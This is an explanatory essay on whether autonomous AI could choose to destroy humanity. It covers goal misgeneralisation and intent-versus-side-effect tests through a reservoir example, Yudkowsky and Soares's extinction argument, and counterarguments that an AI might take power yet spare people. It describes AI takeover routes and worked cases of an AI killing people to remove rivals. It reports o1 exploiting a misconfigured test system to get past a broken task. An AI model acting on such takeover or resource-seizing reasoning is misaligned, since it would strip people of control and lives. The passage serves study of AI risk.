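# Could autonomous AI systems choose to destroy humanity?

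## What it would mean for an AI system to choose our destruction

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote as early as 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that they would eventually take control. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

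Some people who take the danger seriously fear a malfunction, or a terrorist with a very capable AI assistant. Others fear that an AI system acting on its own could choose a course of action that it expected to end human civilisation. This last fear is hard to assess until words such as "choose", "want" and "intend", which we ordinarily use only for people and some animals, have a meaning that could apply to a machine.

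### Goals that nobody wrote down

Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing them rule by rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. A second stage often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that developers like and penalises those they don't. Finally, developers may add software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can make plans and carry them out. An autonomous AI system is one that plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one.

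Nobody in this procedure writes down what the finished system will pursue. Reward strengthens whatever internal tendencies produced the rewarded behaviour, and more than one tendency may fit. Suppose a water company trains an AI system to run the gates of a reservoir and rewards it for every day that the town below stays dry, as measured by a gauge at the town bridge. The gauge is accurate throughout training, so a system that aims to keep the town dry and a system that aims to keep the reading low behave identically and earn the same reward. If debris later blocks the gauge and makes its reading wrong, the two systems will behave differently.

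*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this situation as goal-environment ambiguity. It shows that training an agent in an environment where two goals can't be distinguished can produce an agent that keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The result does not establish how often it happens.

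The company could cause the same trouble through a cruder mistake, by rewarding the system for electricity sold and forgetting to mention the town. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is mostly critical of alarming claims about AI behaviour, but it points to a large literature in which trained systems exploit a badly specified reward. It adds that AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals without instruction. For example, an agent working on a coding problem may decide to download a software library. A goal like this, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, is called an instrumental goal.

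A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what developers, users or society intend. The term applies to a chatbot that flatters its users as well as to the reservoir system that targets the gauge reading. Misalignment doesn't by itself imply danger to life, which depends on what the system can do and what its goal gives it reason to do.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

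"Destruction" can also mean several things. Extinction means that no people remain. A collapse of civilisation means that states, trade and technology fail on a scale that kills a large part of humanity, but some people survive and may or may not rebuild. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the power to decide its own future, which could happen with everyone alive and even comfortable. An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any permanent loss of comparable gravity, so even a terrible collapse would not count as one if the survivors recovered.

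Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, show why disempowerment needs its own name. They examine the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task. They suggest such AI might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Two of the dangers they describe are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival builds superintelligence first, or the race sets off a war. The third is that machines take control of humanity's future. They argue that a state with superintelligence might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead.

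Such an event would be a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity, whether or not people survive. A takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. An argument for one of these outcomes does not necessarily support another. For example, a system with a reason to stop people from interfering has a reason to make them powerless, but concluding that it has a reason to kill them requires a further premise.

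### One flood, four explanations

One night the reservoir system opens the gates, and the water kills several hundred people in the town below. Investigators know what happened, but they do not yet know what relation the system had to the deaths. At least four are possible.

Perhaps the system's model of the river was out of date, so it calculated that the channel would carry the water without flooding. In that case the deaths were an accident, which here means harm that the system did not predict when it acted.

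The system might instead have predicted the flood correctly and opened the gates anyway. Its score rises when it sells electricity, the price had peaked that night, and running the water through the turbines added more to its score than the penalty for drowning a town took away. The deaths themselves didn't raise its score, but were a side effect that it foresaw and accepted.

In another version of the case, the system kills the townspeople because every day they draw off water that it could turn into electricity. Their deaths are an intended means of keeping that water in the reservoir.

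The remaining possibility is that the deaths were an intended end, meaning that the system wanted the townspeople dead and would have opened the gates even if it gained nothing else.

How much better engineering helps depends on why the flood happened. A more accurate river model would have prevented the accidental flood, but it would not have stopped a system that was willing to accept a flood. A system that wanted the flood would have used the better model to help cause it.

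*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell a machine's aims from its side effects without appealing to feelings. In the test's simplest form, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to produce the outcome. The paper's example is a woman who waters her plants to make them grow, and who would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

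To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that in the side-effect case the system gains 10 points from the electricity and loses 3 from the flood. Opening the gates scores 7 and keeping them shut scores 0. If a tributary has burst its banks and will flood the town anyway, keeping the gates shut scores −3 and opening them still scores 7. The system still opens them, so the flood was not its reason. In the case of the thirsty town, suppose the system gains 10 points from the water saved by flooding the town and loses 2 from the water wasted in the flood. Opening the gates scores 8 and keeping them shut scores 0. If the tributary will flood the town anyway, opening the gates still scores 8, but keeping them shut scores 10. The system now keeps them shut, so the flood was its reason for opening them.

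This does not show whether the deaths are a means or an end, because a system that wanted the deaths for their own sake would also do nothing if the tributary were going to cause them anyway. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the system would still flood the town if the residents had stopped drawing water. If it would not, it wanted the deaths only as a means.

Ward and colleagues refine the test to cover agents that act for several reasons, none sufficient alone, and outcomes that the agent causes in some circumstances but that happen by luck in others. In the formal version, a causal graph represents the situation as the agent understands it. An agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to something the agent values. The steps of a successful plan count as intended along with its goal, so a robot that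 resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist. Because the graph represents the agent's own beliefs, a hostile agent can cause a death it wants without intending to cause it that way. In an old example from philosophy, a man driving to murder his uncle loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

Real cases will fall between the four relations. A system that put the chance of a flood at one in twenty and opened the gates anyway did not exactly foresee the deaths, but "accident" is too lenient a word. Lawyers would call this recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes systems that are harder to judge because they never explicitly predict the results of their actions. They have learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations,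 so there may be no forecast of a flood for an investigator to find.

All of this is different from misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses the system to cause it. If a saboteur orders the system to open the gates, the saboteur is the killer and has used the system as a weapon. Ashton borrows the term "hard AI crime" from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch for the contrasting case, in which a system does something that would be criminal if a person did it, and learned to do it without instruction from its owners. Possibly nobody is criminally responsible in that case. The distinction is less clear when a system understands its orders, since it may predict the deaths as clearly as the saboteur does and bring them about as a means of obeying. This is still misuse because the purpose came from the saboteur, without whom the system would have had no reason to flood anything.

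### Intending and foreseeing

People have long disputed whether intending a death is morally different from merely foreseeing it. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas. In the usual example, one wartime pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people condemn the first pilot and excuse the second.

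The doctrine therefore helps distinguish the flood that the system accepted as a side effect from the flood that it used as a means. It doesn't help with the accident, which the system didn't foresee. It also adds nothing about harm as an end, because nearly everyone already agrees that aiming at harm for its own sake is wrong, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. The doctrine excuses a side effect only if the good is in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. Drowning a town for one night's electricity prices meets neither requirement.

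Criminal law is stricter about harm that someone foresees but does not want. Ashton recounts a textbook case in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if it explodes. English courts allow a jury to find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in American states, treats such knowledge as the most serious mental state after purpose. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm as a foreseen side effect more often than as a goal, because they pursue one objective single-mindedly and notoriously lack common sense.

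Everyday judgement often agrees with the courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a case similar to one from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A worker whose job is to pump water into a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. The worker poisons the household intentionally, despite wishing nobody harm.

This stricter standard seems right for judging whether an AI system could choose to destroy humanity. A system that foresaw that its plan would cause extinction and went ahead would have chosen an act it knew would kill everyone, and the deaths would be the same whatever its goal was. By this standard, the system chose to destroy the town if it accepted the flood, used the flood or wanted the deaths. It did not choose to do so if it failed to foresee the flood because its river model was wrong.

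The boundary between side effect and means is also less clear than the examples suggest. Suppose an automatic pumping station in the middle of the town takes the water, and the system floods the town to wreck the station. The deaths themselves don't serve its goal, so by Ward and colleagues' test it intended the flood but not the deaths, a distinction that seems artificial. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. The entry also describes experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The same tendency would affect anyone judging an AI system's conduct after a disaster.

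### What choosing requires of a machine

This section uses "predicted", "accepted" and "wanted" in a functional sense, to describe what happens in the system without claiming that it feels anything. In the same sense, a machine chooses when it predicts the outcomes of several possible actions, compares them, and acts on the result, so that a different result would have led to a different action.

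In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) sets somewhat stricter conditions. A system must act on representations of how things are and how they should be, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its goals and representations must make the difference to what it does. To test whether a system meets these conditions, List adapts Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting what something does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats successful prediction of this kind as evidence of agency, not as its definition.

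List denies that a thermostat can choose. We could say that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, but a description of its mechanism is simpler and explains its behavior equally well. He says the same of a chess computer. That verdict is debatable here because List is explaining free will, which a theory of danger doesn't need. A chess computer does compare possible moves and act on the result, and a similar program controlling a reservoir could drown a town in the same way.

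*AI and World Models* (2026) makes the bluntest objection to attributing intentions to AI systems, arguing that strictly only digital electronics happens inside the computer and that an account in those terms is complete. On this view, talk of an AI system's intentions is a mistaken human reflex. List replies that the same argument would rule out human intentions, since people are also entirely physical systems, yet nobody explains an election by describing the voters' neurons. The same thing can be described at several levels, and a lower-level description does not make a higher-level one false. He answers the worry about determinism in a similar way. The exact state of every circuit may fix what happens next, while the system's broader state, described in terms of its goals and options, leaves several actions possible.

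That reply shows that software could have intentions, but the sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that a particular language model has any. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why the intentional stance works better on dogs. We know that a dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from how it behaves around an unattended plate. With a language model, we are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In the reservoir example, we would expect to find the gates open whether the system wanted the town safe but had a bad map, or wanted the town destroyed and had a good one.

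Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" to research from the 1970s on whether apes could learn sign language. Researchers then persuaded themselves that the apes were learning it, in part because trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers who find AI systems scheming risk repeating the mistake, since a language model can play almost any role that a prompt suggests. Playing a schemer convincingly does not show that a model wants to scheme. They therefore insist on separating capability, what a system can do, from propensity, its tendency to attempt it. They say they want stricter methods because they take the larger danger seriously.

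Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, desires or agency. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow language agents (agents built around a language model) to have beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people ascribe to them. These claims are compatible, since the theories could allow language agents to have beliefs and desires even though nobody has yet shown that they do.

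Whether an AI system is only playing a role, like an actor, matters a good deal for predicting its behavior but less for safety. If a system floods towns only when a prompt casts it as a villain, its behavior in a contrived test is a poor guide to its behavior at work. But once a system can act in the world, for example by opening a reservoir's gates, playing the role through to the end does the same damage as acting from conviction.

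### Why neither malice nor consciousness is needed

Of the four floods, only the one in which deaths are an end in themselves involves anything like malice, and most of the argument that AI could destroy humanity doesn't depend on malice. In the usual argument, people die because a system pursuing something else is indifferent to them, or because they stand in its way. Instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals would lead to many of the same instrumental goals, is meant to explain why people might so often stand in the way.

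Whether an AI system could choose our destruction also largely doesn't depend on whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes consciousness, which is about being, from intelligence, which is about doing. The two go together in animals and may depend on the same features of a mind, but neither includes the other by definition. List reaches the same view about choice, since a system could weigh options and act on the result with no inner experience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the point to safety, where the danger depends on whether a system can model its own situation, notice when people are watching it and plan accordingly, not on whether it is conscious.

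*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) offers one serious argument that consciousness does matter. It describes an AI system that regards itself as conscious and takes morality seriously. Such a system might conclude that its own welfare outweighs ours so heavily that killing all humans would be right. A system that could prove it had no experiences would have no such welfare to weigh, and might not see why its own shutdown mattered. This is a reason to care what AI systems believe about themselves, but it does not show that a system must be conscious to be dangerous, because a system with no experiences could falsely believe it was conscious and act on that belief.

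## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone

The best-known argument that AI would wipe out humanity doesn't require the AI to be hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted by DT Next, they write that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

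In brief, the argument is that training produces capable systems whose final goals nobody chose, that hardly any of those goals would give a system a reason to keep people alive, and that an agent far more capable than humans would achieve its goals.

### Bostrom's paperclips

Much of this argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) describes existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome if machine intelligence grows explosively. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the argument premise by premise. One premise is that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to gain control of every resource on Earth, including people. Another, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a superintelligence could be highly capable of pursuing a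 goal that seems idiotic to us. It would have a reason to take the resources because more material and more security would help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It makes itself more intelligent because a more intelligent machine can make more paperclips, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* explains. Eventually it converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In remarks on the Oxford Martin School's website, Bostrom points out that it would also have a use for the material in our bodies, homes and food.

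The owners in the paperclip example didn't specify that they should be kept alive, but the machine did pursue the goal they gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares think real developers are worse off. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which both men helped to write, distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal for a system, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers the inner problem more basic and says developers are nowhere near solving it. On this view, a developer who asked for paperclips would get a machine with some other goal, which nobody could have predicted.

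### What training selects for

MIRI's main evidence that training produces unintended goals is human evolution. Natural selection had a single criterion, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind. It gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. Someone who knew only the criterion would not have predicted that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer their ice cream frozen. MIRI expects AI training to work the same way, rewarding success but producing a messy set of goals that match success only under training conditions.

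Unlike evolution, developers can choose the training examples, look at the results and try again. MIRI grants that deep learning is less random than natural selection but thinks it also finds simple solutions that barely work and then builds on them. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun is more confident, saying "We will design their desires", according to La Nación's *Catastrofistas contra aceleracionistas*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that the history of engineering is full of brilliant optimists who met problems far harder than they expected. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AIs will end up with the wrong desires.

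Proponents have a better argument about testing. An AI may be behaving well because people can still correct it. No laboratory test gives it a real opportunity to take over the world, so no test shows what it would do with one. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* argues that people could probably solve the problem with unlimited time and retries, but that the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. The point about testing is sound, but it also makes the prediction hard to check. If good behaviour today tells us little about a superintelligence, it shouldn't reassure us, but we haven't directly observed the bad goals either.

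An AI with a strange goal would do little harm if it gave up easily. Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to persist. During a hacking test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start the program, and made the program output the answer. OpenAI had rewarded o1 for correct answers to difficult questions, which taught it to notice errors, back up and try another approach.

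Yudkowsky doubts that companies would avoid the danger by building a more easygoing AI, partly for commercial reasons. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and never bothered anyone, he argues, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that laziness is unstable, because the easiest way for a lazy AI to get something done may be to build an energetic one to do it.

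The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of the book makes sense only if machines want things in the way conscious beings do. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a leading chess program, "wants" to win, they answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." For chess that seems right, since Stockfish plays just as well whether or not we say it wants to win. But Stockfish has the same goal in every position. Whether a trained AI would pursue one set of goals as steadily across everything it does is a question about its behaviour, which a definition of "want" can't settle.

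### Why the plan would have no place for people

Suppose a superintelligence ends up with some odd goal and pursues it relentlessly. People would survive if they were useful to it, but the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* argue that almost any problem has a more efficient solution than humans. This could be true even of a goal that sounds friendly. An AI that wanted to receive as many thank-you messages as possible might start by helping people, then discover that it could build machines that send thanks all day and need no food.

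Most possible states of the world don't contain living people, so most goals an AI could have would lead to a world without them. Not knowing which goal it would have doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. MIRI compares that mistake to a lottery player who thinks the odds are even because a ticket either wins or loses. The strength of this argument depends on how the AI gets its goal. Training on enormous amounts of human writing doesn't pick a goal at random, and it may favour goals in which people matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's case therefore also depends on the claim that the goals training favours would still leave people out once a superintelligence could get exactly what it wanted.

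A more hopeful suggestion is that the solar system is big enough for the AI to leave us our small part of it. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth, seen from the Sun, covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, which he could easily afford to send you but won't. Yudkowsky insists that the comparison shows only that being rich is not a reason to give. It leaves open whether the AI might have some other reason to spare us.

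The argument also depends on the AI being able to defeat humanity. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, comparing the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than we do. MIRI asks us to imagine, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that having to run experiments would slow them down. Whether an AI could turn fast thinking into physical power over everyone on Earth is a separate, large question.

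### Three routes to extinction

MIRI describes three kinds of behaviour that could kill everyone, and they differ in what the AI intends.

The AI might build too much. If its machines built more machines, its industry could keep doubling until waste products and heat made the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI thinks this could take only a few months, and compares us to the crabgrass on a construction site. A system that could plan such industry could also predict its effect on us. By the test that Ward and colleagues propose, the deaths would be a foreseen side effect, because the AI would have built the same factories on an empty planet.

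People also depend on sunlight, water, food and air, all of which an AI could use for other things. Whether it would intend the resulting deaths depends on how they came about. If it took the sunlight and the Earth froze, the deaths would again be a side effect. If it killed people because they kept consuming what it wanted, the deaths would be an intended means, as they were when the reservoir system flooded a town that drew off its water. Yudkowsky's slogan describes another version, in which the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. An AI after your atoms intends to take your body apart. The problem of closeness arises again here, because a corpse would serve the AI equally well and so, strictly speaking, it doesn't intend your death.

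Finally, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might have different goals and enough power to interfere with the first. If the first one foresaw this, it would have a reason to stop us.

But an AI could stop people without killing them. An example with invented numbers shows what else the argument needs. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 points to the AI if it keeps control. If it leaves people free, there is a 5% chance that they build a rival which takes half of that future, an expected loss of 25 points. Guarding everyone forever would use up 5 points, because people are clever and will keep trying to get around the guards. Killing everyone would use up 1 point. The AI therefore kills everyone, though this leaves it only 4 points out of 1,000 better off than guarding them.

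The AI has chosen to kill. It compared three futures and picked one because it has no people in it. If a plague were about to kill everyone anyway, the AI wouldn't give up the point, so our deaths are its reason for acting. But they are only a means, because if people had permanently lost the ability to build computers, the AI would gain nothing by killing them and wouldn't do it. The AI's choice involves no hatred, just as a burglar can shoot the only witness without hating him.

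Soares has described a similar motive. He doesn't expect human-like malice, but an AI could treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit it or shut it down, according to IBTimes UK's 2026 article *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

An AI with this motive would still have to choose when to act. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has examined the possibility that an AI could doom itself by killing all humans. An AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason to keep people alive while they still ran the power stations and chip factories it depended on. The danger from this motive would come later, once the AI no longer needed people.

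Removing rivals is the clearest case of choosing to destroy humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider another outcome most likely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the book's online supplement, they expect the AI to consume the Earth for resources while pursuing some other goal. Much of the killing would be a side effect, but it would still count as a choice by the criminal law's stricter standard, because the AI would know that its plan would kill everyone.

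### Horses, cattle and trade

A common reply is that the AI would do better to trade with us. This reply relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's discovery that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
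|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 of the hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at everything. The table leaves out the possibility that Freedonia invades and takes Sylvania's land, because Ricardo's law only compares trading with not trading and assumes that both countries go on existing.

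Horses are Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example of what can happen to workers who can be replaced. For centuries people fed horses because they did useful work. After the car arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay. The number of horses fell dramatically, and many of the surplus animals went to the glue factory. Horses could still do some jobs, but being able to do a job doesn't protect you if somebody can use your food to get it done better.

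Cattle look like a counterexample, since we are much cleverer than they are and could wipe them out, but we keep them in enormous numbers. Pessimists answer that we keep cows because we can't yet turn the same grass and atoms into something we like better. If meat grown in factories becomes cheap and good, the number of cattle may fall as the number of horses did. A superintelligence would be much better than we are at rearranging matter, so it could presumably replace us with something it preferred sooner than we can replace cattle. Being useful also doesn't protect individual cattle, since a farm can keep a herd going for centuries while killing every animal in it.

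The analogies do show that usefulness is fragile protection, but people differ from horses in other ways. Our position would be worse in one respect, because we could build a rival that threatens the AI, while horses can't build anything that threatens us. It would be better in another, because horses never had anything to bargain with.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) builds an economic model around that difference, in which an AI gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that people own. The AI gains most by stealing the zinc, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished, so a credible threat of punishment makes it buy. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If people can't punish the AI, they may be able to move to a rival AI that robs them less. If there is no rival, a patient AI still does better by taxing people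 than by ruining them, because ruined people produce nothing to tax. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people could refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor flee.

This is a good answer to the claim that power plus indifference leads directly to extinction, but it works only while human labour is worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the land, energy and materials that keep people alive. Once that labour is worth less, even a patient AI would have a reason to get rid of people. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that human labour would stay valuable enough to prevent this.

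The remaining horses survived mostly because some people like horses. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little, but their own account of evolution makes it hard to justify sharing their confidence. Natural selection produced people who are fond of horses, slapstick and ice cream, though it did not specifically select for those tastes. A process that gives an AI unpredictable goals might also give it some fondness for people.

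### How much the argument has to carry

In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds even more certain, but its online supplement compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, a warning that doesn't rule out a miracle cure.

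Neither man had softened his view by late 2026. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (Stellar Moments, 2026) reports that at a January debate Yudkowsky still held that if anyone builds a black-box superintelligence, everyone dies. In September, Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that everyone's death is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. A month later he said on a podcast that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). That estimate depends on when somebody builds a superintelligence as well as on what it would do, so it doesn't lower the 90% estimate. Soares added that the outcome is not inevitable. He compared his confidence to expecting to lose a chess game against Magnus Carlsen without knowing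 which piece will deliver checkmate. However, we expect Carlsen to win because we have seen him play many games, and we have no such record for a superintelligence.

A figure above 90% is hard to justify for an argument with this many steps. Even assuming somebody builds a superintelligence, it must have goals that its developers didn't intend, pursue them without ever having enough, place no value on human lives, and be able to defeat us. For all four to be true with 90% probability, their probabilities must average about 97%, each conditional on the ones before it.

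Having three routes to extinction strengthens only the last stage of the argument, because an AI too strong to worry about rivals might still take our sunlight. The earlier stages still matter, since an AI without long-term goals would have much less reason to gather resources or eliminate rivals, and an AI that cared about us might avoid all three routes. In the invented example, the AI would have guarded people instead of killing them if it had valued their survival at just 5 points out of 1,000. The argument therefore depends more on the premise that the AI wouldn't care even that much than on anything about paperclips. Critics dispute this premise when they reply that sparing humanity would take few of the AI's resources.

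## The case that AI could take power and leave people alive

Some researchers who regard an AI takeover as a serious danger don't expect it to kill everyone. In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied that billions of people might well die in a takeover, but he put the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave his own rough estimates in the same discussion and explained his reasoning at greater length in Redwood's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

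Both men think an AI might let people live even if developers fail to align it. They argue that keeping people alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a weak preference for doing so could be enough.

### What it would cost to spare us

Sunlight gives a sense of how small the cost might be. Simple geometry confirms Yudkowsky's figure for the gap that an AI would have to leave for us in its solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the same distance:

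πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The gap would therefore cost the AI less than half a billionth of its energy.

Suppose the AI values the Sun's whole output at a trillion points, so that leaving the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth loses it about 450 points. If it values our survival at a millionth of the total, or a million points, it leaves the gap, but if it values our survival at only 100 points, it closes the gap and the Earth freezes. In general, the AI spares people if the weight it gives their survival is greater than the share of its resources needed to spare them.

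The AI could also keep people alive on a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's calculation all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of that sunlight. This figure leaves out the energy lost in growing food.

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of sparing people, for an AI, would be delay. A superintelligence that wanted resources would probably look far beyond the solar system, and the longer it waited, the more galaxies the expansion of the universe would carry out of reach. He guesses that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industry by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. If the reachable galaxies slipped away evenly over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI only about one galaxy in 120 billion.

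If an AI gave human welfare only a very small weight, people might survive only in an unpleasant way. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled. Shelters would take more than scanning people's brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared about us just enough to provide the shelters would not preserve the rest of the Earth.

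The same reasoning applies to the fear that people would build a rival superintelligence. In the earlier invented example, the AI killed everyone because guarding them used 5 points out of 1,000 and killing them used only 1. Christiano thinks guarding would take a far smaller share, and that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. Soares holds that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them forever. Both could be right, but if guarding people takes less than a trillionth of what the AI has, the AI would need hardly any fondness for them to choose guarding over killing.

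### Where a little kindness might come from

All of this fails if the AI gives human survival no weight. Christiano expects it to give some weight mainly because messy processes produce minds with many different preferences, and only one of them has to favour us. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He points out that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

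Yudkowsky replies that human kindness grew out of peculiarities of our history, such as trading favours in small groups and using empathy to predict one another, and that an AI would have a different history. Christiano finds this unconvincing because kindness looks less like a fluke if it has many separate causes. Developers also train AIs on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward the AIs for treating people well. This training seems at least as likely to produce a little kindness as anything in our own past.

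Still, human kindness is a mixed precedent. A billionth of the world economy is about $100,000 a year, and people certainly spend more than that on monkeys. Most kinds of monkey still exist, but we have cleared much of the forest they lived in. An AI that was as kind to us as we are to monkeys might prevent our extinction without preventing billions of deaths.

An AI with no kindness might still keep us alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt relies on this possibility more than on kindness. The AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humanity alive. He also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. A distant civilisation that cared about species like ours could in theory influence the AI this way.

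Soares says one version of this idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, seems like mumbo-jumbo to him, but he finds it plausible that an AI might store our brain states and sell them to aliens. However, a buyer might be satisfied with a recording, and a person whose copy is never run is no better off than if they had simply died. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* point out that frozen copies of people would take fewer resources to keep than a living population, and that the AI could sell them to buyers with very different tastes.

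### Why a small price may still be too high

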